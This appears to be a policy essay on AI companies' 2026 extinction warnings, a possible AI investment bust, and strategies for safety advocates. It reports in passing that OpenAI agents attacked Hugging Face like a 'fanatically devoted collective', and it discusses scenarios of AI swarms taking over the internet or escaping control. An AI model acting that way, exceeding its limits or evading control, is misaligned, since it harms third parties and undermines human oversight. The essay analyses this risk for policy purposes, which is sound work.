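Some evidence suggests that advocates helped the industry. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind find funding. But DeepMind got that help when few investors had heard of AGI, and companies with hundreds of millions of users can now do their own publicity. Officials also had other reasons to want AI. In 2025 David Sacks dismissed talk of imminent AGI but still treated AI as a race that America had to win.

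Scherer argues that officials should worry about the bubble instead of the apocalypse. In his account, language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, so engineers will never remove the errors, and linking models together as agents often amplifies them. He therefore considers mass unemployment as speculative as extinction. He complains that even the industry's opponents have accepted its story. A report by Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years, a figure his staff got by asking ChatGPT.

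The technical half of Scherer's argument now looks weak, because machines that could only produce plausible text would be unlikely to have proved the theorems of autumn 2026. The financial half doesn't depend on it. Eight technology companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500's value, and many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so Scherer thinks a crash is likely if AI transforms the economy even somewhat more slowly than markets assume. Such a crash would come while AI was still improving. Officials who had come to see AI as either a bubble or a catastrophic danger might then take the crash as proof that the danger was imaginary.

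### From Coxon's resignation to the November proposals

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon apparently expected suspicion, since he added that these fears were not a "marketing stunt". Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

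That Saturday, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

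Amodei's rivals supported him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed 90 minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Late that night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape regulation for their own benefit.

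The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. In October Anthropic circulated a draft safety bill in Congress, which drew complaints from several sides. It also filed for its own share sale that month, and its shares began trading in November.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what a law should contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the most advanced models. The government would be able to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. They also reported that Sacks, by then co-chair of the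 president's science and technology council, replied that the plan was obvious "regulatory capture".

### How commentators explained the warnings

Critics of the companies disagreed about whether the warnings were sincere. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, thought they showed desperation, since companies hoping to list at more than a trillion dollars would not normally criticize their own product, and OpenAI expected to burn through $278 billion by 2030. He compared the industry to the banks that called themselves too big to fail in 2008. Amodei wanted exemptions from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate their pace, and Howell thought this would amount to a cartel. Like Howell, McNamee thought the real danger was financial.

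Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving the warnings mean them. He thinks they are wrong because they belong to the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He also thinks that even sincere warnings work as marketing.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball gave a similar account of how the companies came to believe their own story. He argued that they had spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand. Interviewers therefore seldom asked why they should trust Coxon or Hubinger on the future of humanity.

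If Howell is right, a crash would confirm that the companies were in financial trouble when they gave the warnings. On Karpf's account, it would be little evidence of insincerity, because people can sincerely believe something and still run out of money. Karpf looks forward to the bubble bursting, which he hopes will shift power within the industry. Like Remmelt, he wants to use the industry's weakness, but he also wants local campaigns against data centres to slow the industry down first.

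The journalist Karl Bode saw distraction as the main harm. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) complained that reporters who wrote about doomsday were ignoring regulators that no longer functioned. He said there was no evidence that software was about to gain full human awareness, but the case for AI risk requires only that AI be capable and have the wrong goals. He also accepted that criminals could use AI agents to make biological weapons or attack a power grid, which puts him closer to some safety advocates than his title implies. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle his complaint, because they measured readers' concerns and not how newspapers divide their space.

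These articles show which arguments critics could use after a bust, but not how many people accept them. Polls that September found wide concern about AI. Politicians' reactions are more useful evidence. In late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and White House advisers were tired of company heads who switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in one appearance. Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe.

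Neither of them argued that AI was too weak to be dangerous. Khanna wanted the government to enforce existing law aggressively, according to Howell. Officials can evidently lose patience with the people giving a warning while still wanting to control the technology. They can also lose patience for ordinary reasons. Amodei had attended a meeting with President Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites, and one official told Curi that the company was "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

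### Danger as a reason to buy or to sell

The charge that AI companies' warnings are advertising assumes that a frightening product attracts investors. Howell assumed the opposite, writing that nobody would invest in an industry that admitted to such a liability. Anthropic's share sale was a test of these assumptions. The company told investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share sale (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

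Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares anyway, at $83 each. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), though they fell below $83 the following week. Howell was wrong that nobody would invest. But the sale doesn't show that the warning attracted buyers, because they may have ignored it.

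Investors choosing between shares, bonds and cash can ignore the possibility of extinction, because all three would be worthless if everyone died. Someone who expects extinction may prefer to spend the money now, but that is a reason to sell bonds as well as shares. Smaller disasters matter more to share prices because investors would survive them. The filing warned that a serious safety incident could harm Anthropic's business, and some of the selling in November reflected fear of tougher regulation after the midterms. An investor who thinks extinction is unlikely can therefore still see the companies' warnings as a reason to sell, because legislators may believe them.

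Anthropic's filing is poor evidence about the company's motives for warning about AI risk. The law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and shareholders may sue over an omitted danger, so lawyers include even remote ones. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) found that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, some as ordinary as losing key staff.

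### What the warnings cost the people who gave them

A warning is good evidence of what a speaker believes only if someone who did not believe it would probably have stayed silent. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes a warning. She expects an executive who believes it to issue it 90% of the time, and one who doesn't to issue it 60% of the time, because the warning makes the product sound impressive. Hearing the warning raises her estimate that the executive is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

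Now suppose the executive also delays a valuable product. She expects half of the sincere executives to do this, but only a tenth of the others. Her estimate of the probability that the executive is sincere rises to 88%. She now has much better reason to reject the charge that the warning is advertising, though a sincere executive may still be wrong about AI.

Coxon gave up a well-paid job, but Karpf expected him to find another in AI safety within a week. OpenAI postponed its share sale, though Howell thought it probably had little choice. Anthropic's sacrifices are easier to measure because Amodei has described what he wants the law to require of every leading company.

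| | Proposed for the law | Done by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Compulsory | In place since October |
| Wait before a much stronger model may help build the next | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Slower training and release | Government power to block either | Next model's pretraining delayed by at least six weeks |

The six-week delay is the best evidence of sincerity. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic also benefited from the delay, since its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement,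 according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Technology shares had been recovering for a week, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but the delay can't have frightened them much.

The 14-day wait is less impressive, at under a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose. The Straits Times saw the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Some safety advocates were scathing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, in which case six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 extra days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop at once, whatever its competitors do.

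Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also argues that a leading company can spread good practice, since recruits and customers reward it and rivals copy it. This "Race to the Top" may well be real, but it makes commercial success part of the safety plan, so Anthropic could use it to defend almost any profitable decision, including the share sale. Karpf (2026) concluded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

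### Who gave the warning first

The companies did not invent the danger to sell their products, because other people described it before those products existed. I. J. Good described it in 1965, and Michie's group at Lake Como discussed machines taking over in 1972. Ball's own article mentions Stephen Hawking's warnings and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. It also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. On the BBC's *Newsnight* the day after Coxon's announcement, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable".

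The industry therefore did not invent the idea. Ball could reply that it took advantage of an old one, and he does say that companies drew on a long history of stories about intelligent machines. That claim is about why people listen to the warnings, and it could be true even if the danger is real.

Karpf's argument about the Rationalists is a better reason for doubt. If a hundred people learned a conclusion from one another, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion. This may apply to many employees of AI companies, but it doesn't explain well why the mostly academic researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues have similar worries.

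The newest warnings are harder to check independently. Outsiders had argued for decades that a very capable AI might escape control, but Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months rests partly on what he has seen inside Anthropic. METR has examined some of the evidence, though critics question METR's independence. Joe Benton, another former Anthropic employee, called Coxon's account broadly accurate, but Howell pointed out that Benton had since moved to METR, which works with Anthropic. Many people with no financial stake in AI warn of the general danger, but listeners must largely take the companies' word for the most urgent dates, so those dates would lose the most support if a bust discredited the companies.

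### Whether the rules would bind the companies

Under Amodei's November proposals, officials could stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, and a regulator could lengthen the waiting period. Companies rarely advertise by asking the government to take the power to ban their products, so the proposals are considerable evidence against the simplest version of the charge that the warnings are advertising.

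Sacks objects that a rule can apply to everyone and still favour the largest companies, because audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". For example, a $50 million audit programme would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and all the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. His objection is weaker for the waiting period, which would apply to a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities and so would mostly slow the leading companies.

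It also matters which models the law covers. Anthropic's October draft treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier systems. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. But exempting small models is also risky, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen pointed out.

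The October draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had said it would accept only if the federal rules were rigorous. A senior Anthropic policy official backed away from parts of the draft after a backlash. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The later position would restrict Anthropic more, but officials who had seen the company change its position within weeks had some reason to wonder how long the new one would last.

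Karpf doubted that evaluators inside a company would restrain it. He argued that bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish banks, and that without that threat the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, and said they might hope for far better-paid jobs at the company they were judging. Amodei's proposal to make evaluators compulsory addresses part of this criticism, but a law would still have to specify who pays them.

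Legislators can regulate AI without trusting Amodei. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted the government to regulate AI rather than leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators who write their own rules would also have less to explain if those companies later lost their investors' money. They would still have to address Sacks's point about fixed costs, which would matter more after a bust because start-ups would struggle to raise money for audits.

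## What advocates have been advised to argue before and after a bust

Since 2024, friends and critics have given safety advocates plenty of advice about what to argue, much of it conflicting. Some want advocates to stop talking about dates, while others think that would mislead people. Some want them to campaign hard after a crash, while Leicht wants many of them to stay out of public view for a while.

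### Arguing without a date

One common suggestion is to talk less about when advanced AI will arrive and more about how unprepared people are for it. An advocate might tell a minister that developers cannot reliably check what goals their systems have, that few governments can test those systems, and that fixing either problem will take years. All of this would still be true if 2027 passed without advanced AI. *Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that favours a pause in AI development, argues that a policy is "probably too finicky" to be worth working on if every small change in the forecasts affects it.

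If advocates give no date, a minister has little reason to act this year instead of next. A lack of preparation is urgent only if time might be short, so advocates have to give at least a rough idea of how likely that is.

Ord recommends giving a range. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he divides Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in early 2026, by American presidential terms. It implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. An official can see from this that planning for only one of those terms would be a mistake.

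But officials can also use a wide range of dates as an excuse not to act. Ord expects many ministers to pick whichever date suits them, much as a mayor might ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Some campaigners add that hedged language suits researchers but has never made politicians act quickly.

Another way to earn trust is to start with small forecasts that people can soon check. The expired climate deadlines that Rode and Fischbeck collected seem to support this approach. An adviser might publish 20 forecasts for the coming year, such as how long a programming task AI will manage by June. If she gives each an 80% chance, about 16 should come true. This would expose advisers who are confidently wrong. However, skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting whether AI will resist human control, and if advanced AI is close, she may not have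 time to build a record.

### Saying that AI may come soon

Suppose an advocate expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers within a year or two. If she talks to an official only about a general lack of preparation, the official may assume there is time for a commission and a two-year consultation. She can leave the date off a poster as a choice of emphasis, but it is misleading to avoid the question when an official asks about timing. An honest answer would include both the early date and the chance that it is wrong.

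Short timelines are also a reason to act quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat the recent move towards earlier forecasts as a real signal, because several independent methods show it. It also warns that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time if AI reaches human level between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders expect. Officials can therefore begin with the preparations that take the least time.

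Which timeline to plan for is partly a separate question and depends on who is planning. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% better with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 case, where cutting the risk by one percentage point would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

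Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy experts can do this, so they should concentrate on short timelines. Donors have more reason to plan for 2035, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by the end of 2027. Teaching students and supporting candidates for state office are also useful mainly if AI comes later. Forethought says these estimates are rough, but they suggest an adviser who sees ministers every week and a foundation that trains graduates could reasonably plan for different dates.

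The strongest objection to stressing short timelines is that a mistake also hurts people who didn't make it. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field during 2027 because so many news outlets reported "AI 2027" as a firm prediction. He thinks governments do too little to guard against advanced AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may be planning too much around that possibility. He wants them to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if advanced AI takes decades.

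### Rules that wait for the danger

Advocates could avoid much of the argument about dates by asking for rules that take effect only when AI becomes dangerous. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a company or regulator first names a capability that would call for stricter precautions, such as being able to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If tests show that a model can do this, the developer must meet conditions on where it stores the model and may release it only in ways that reliably stop even a determined user from getting the advice.

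Until test results trigger the rule, companies only have to prepare a plan and test their models regularly. Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" in 2024, because someone who thinks AI is overhyped can accept a rule that she expects never to take effect. A financing bust would not weaken the case for such a rule, since the rule depends on tests, not share prices. If AI reached a plateau, the rule would not take effect and would cost little.

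People may disagree about whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, says that models reach them ambiguously, and argues that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it definitely is. It proposes that developers act on the commitments they would have made a few years ago. That might stop them from moving the thresholds each time a model approaches one, but they could easily disagree about what they would have promised.

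A regulator could limit the risk directly, for example by forbidding any model that raises the chance of a very costly cyberattack by more than a stated amount. Such a limit is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to measure, and how to enforce it is also unsettled. A company short of money after a bust would be tempted to test carelessly or to argue that a profitable model fell just below the threshold, so the rules would work best if outsiders ran the tests.

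Rules of this kind could also make policy less dependent on product launches, a change Leicht considers overdue. A government could require developers to warn it about expected advances before the public sees them, and advocates could build demonstrations for officials to try. But most people become interested in AI through products. ChatGPT did more to put AI on the political agenda than any briefing paper, and advocates who ignored the next popular product might have no audience for their policies, even if the policies were sound.

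### Keeping quiet after a bust

Unusually, Leicht recommends very little public relations. In August 2025 he thought it was already too late for advocates to protect themselves by hedging. Altman had just called investors overexcited, and Leicht took this as an attempt to create quotations to point to after a crash. He thought officials recognized the motive. He also thought it was "probably not even worth it" for most people to put their doubts on record, because fine distinctions, such as between transformative AI and superintelligence, had not reached the public and probably never would.

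Leicht suggests that people who built their reputations on bold claims about investment and progress should "go into hiding a little bit" if the bubble bursts, because each public appearance would remind officials of what they used to say. He thinks it would be a mistake for an adviser to keep insisting in public that she had predicted only a technical trend and had never said the bubble wouldn't burst, even if that were true.

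Other advocates think it helps to have said publicly that AI shares could crash. They also worry that exaggerating what AI can do now makes the case for safety seem to depend on those claims. These precautions take little effort for anyone who hasn't already made bold claims, and could protect their credibility if shares do crash.

The strongest objection to silence is that officials would hear explanations of the crash mainly from people who thought the danger was imaginary, and Congress might write its new laws before safety advocates spoke up again. Officials would also get no explanation from the people whose forecasts they had relied on. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, asks for public soul-searching instead. It warns against copying the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who it says finds ways to call failed predictions "essentially correct", or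 Elon Musk, who has promised self-driving Teslas within about a year almost every year since 2018.

An adviser can partly meet both demands by staying off television and writing to the officials she briefed. After a financing bust, she could list what she had told them about investment and about capabilities, and attach recent test results from outside the companies. After a plateau, she would have to admit that her main forecast looked wrong. Leicht is right that officials keep old memos, which gives her a good reason to correct hers before someone else does.

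### Preparing a campaign for the crash

Remmelt wants advocates to be ready to attack when AI companies are weak. The first reader to reply asked how to do that, since his post contained no plan. Remmelt answered that experienced organisers had one and that he would publish a summary in about a month, once they had refined it.

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that Congress will scramble for ideas after a crash and shelve any reform that takes time to draft, so lawmakers should start debating reforms now. He wants the government to refuse to bail out AI companies, turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, separate ownership of AI models from ownership of data centres, and create a new regulator for AI and digital markets. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, took part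 in an event that included a discussion of the paper, according to Vanderbilt Law School.

Ramzanali is concerned with the economic damage from overinvestment, not with catastrophe, and some of his proposals could make safety advocates uneasy. A public cloud and public money for AI research that companies had abandoned would keep the chips in use and might speed up AI development. A new regulator could help safety advocates, but only if the law let it test advanced models. Advocates who want safety provisions like that will have to draft them before the crash too. They might propose, for example, that anyone who buys a bankrupt developer's models takes over its safety obligations.

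A campaign that depends on a crash may have to wait for years, as Remmelt's bet shows. Opponents can also accuse its organisers of hoping that people will lose their pensions. Keeping a coalition ready for an event with no date also takes much more money and effort than keeping a draft bill on file.

### Building a broader base

Whether or not a bust comes, advocates could also try to win over people who worry about AI for other reasons. A San Francisco march against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, points out that town meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in.

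Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children tested best, and they offer three psychological reasons for the difference. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take less interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives. Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, since the 1983 film *The Day After* moved the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people then still remembered bombed cities. However, they take all three reasons from general psychology and did not test whether these weaken warnings about AI.

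There is also a political reason. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with it but said she could not act without public support. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, described to Transformer an Ohio family that advocates should be able to reach. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at work, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would start with those worries and bring up extinction later.

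Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the best case against building a popular movement. He argues that such a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, as Britain's campaign to leave the European Union had, while the right demands on AI keep changing. A movement founded on pausing at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but AI campaigners have no such visible measure of whether the risk of extinction is falling. He therefore expects anger at technology companies to take over the movement.

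Leicht also fears that organised support would look fake. He thinks the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws impressed politicians because opposition to the ban seemed to come from ordinary voters. If safety groups had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it. He prefers groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

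Even a successful campaign about children could leave the larger danger unaddressed. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggests that if Congress passed a chatbot bill, politicians could say they had dealt with AI and make no progress on harder problems. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* raises a related worry about advocates who comment on unrelated causes such as housing. If an astronomer warned of an approaching asteroid but also discussed zoning, listeners would wonder how real the asteroid was. The comparison is weaker for worries about jobs and children, since AI is the source of those too.

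Defenders of a broad coalition told Transformer that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that its laws will reflect the views of whoever takes part. Leicht's narrow groups are a reasonable compromise if advocates judge each bill by whether it would restrain a dangerous model, not by how many people it brings to a rally.

### Choosing policies as the odds change

Advocates also have to choose what to ask for. Suppose they are comparing two laws. One makes developers disclose the results of their safety tests, and has a net benefit of 4 units no matter when AI arrives. The other is an emergency halt to training, which does 4 units of harm in any case and 20 units of good only if AI arrives soon. If the chance of that is *p*, the halt has an expected net benefit of 20*p* − 4, which equals the disclosure law's when *p* is 40%.

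The third law in the table imposes the same halt, but only if tests find a dangerous capability. Suppose the law costs 1 unit to run and the tests catch the danger four times in five. If we count only the near-arrival case, its net benefit is 0.8 × 16 × *p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of near arrival. The values of *p* come from the earlier illustrative forecast.

| Law | Before a bust (40%) | After a financing bust (about 28%) | After a plateau (about 6%) |
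|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Emergency halt | 4.0 | 1.5 | −2.8 |
| Halt triggered by tests | 4.1 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

The emergency halt does more harm than good once the chance falls below 20%, but disclosure is worth as much as before. A bust should therefore mainly change which policies advocates argue for, rather than whether they argue for any. The value of the triggered halt depends heavily on how often the tests catch the danger. If they caught it only half the time, the triggered halt would have a net benefit of 2.2 units before the bust and 1.2 after it, less than the emergency halt in both cases.

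The choice also depends on the stakes. Someone who thinks a halt could prevent extinction might value it at 100 units instead of 20. The emergency halt would then net 36 units before a bust and about 24 after a financing bust, and would rank below disclosure only after a plateau. This helps explain why people who want a pause can care so little about changes in timelines.

Their critics doubt that a halt would do that much good. One commenter on the post about soul-searching argued that a pause could hold back medical research, and in March 2026 Leicht, in *Threading the Needle*, called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". The value of campaigning for a law also depends on its chance of passing. If disclosure had a 30% chance and the 100-unit halt had 3%, campaigning for either would be worth about the same before a bust, 1.2 units for disclosure and 1.1 for the halt. After a financing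 bust, campaigning for the halt would be worth 0.7 units, even if it was no harder to pass.
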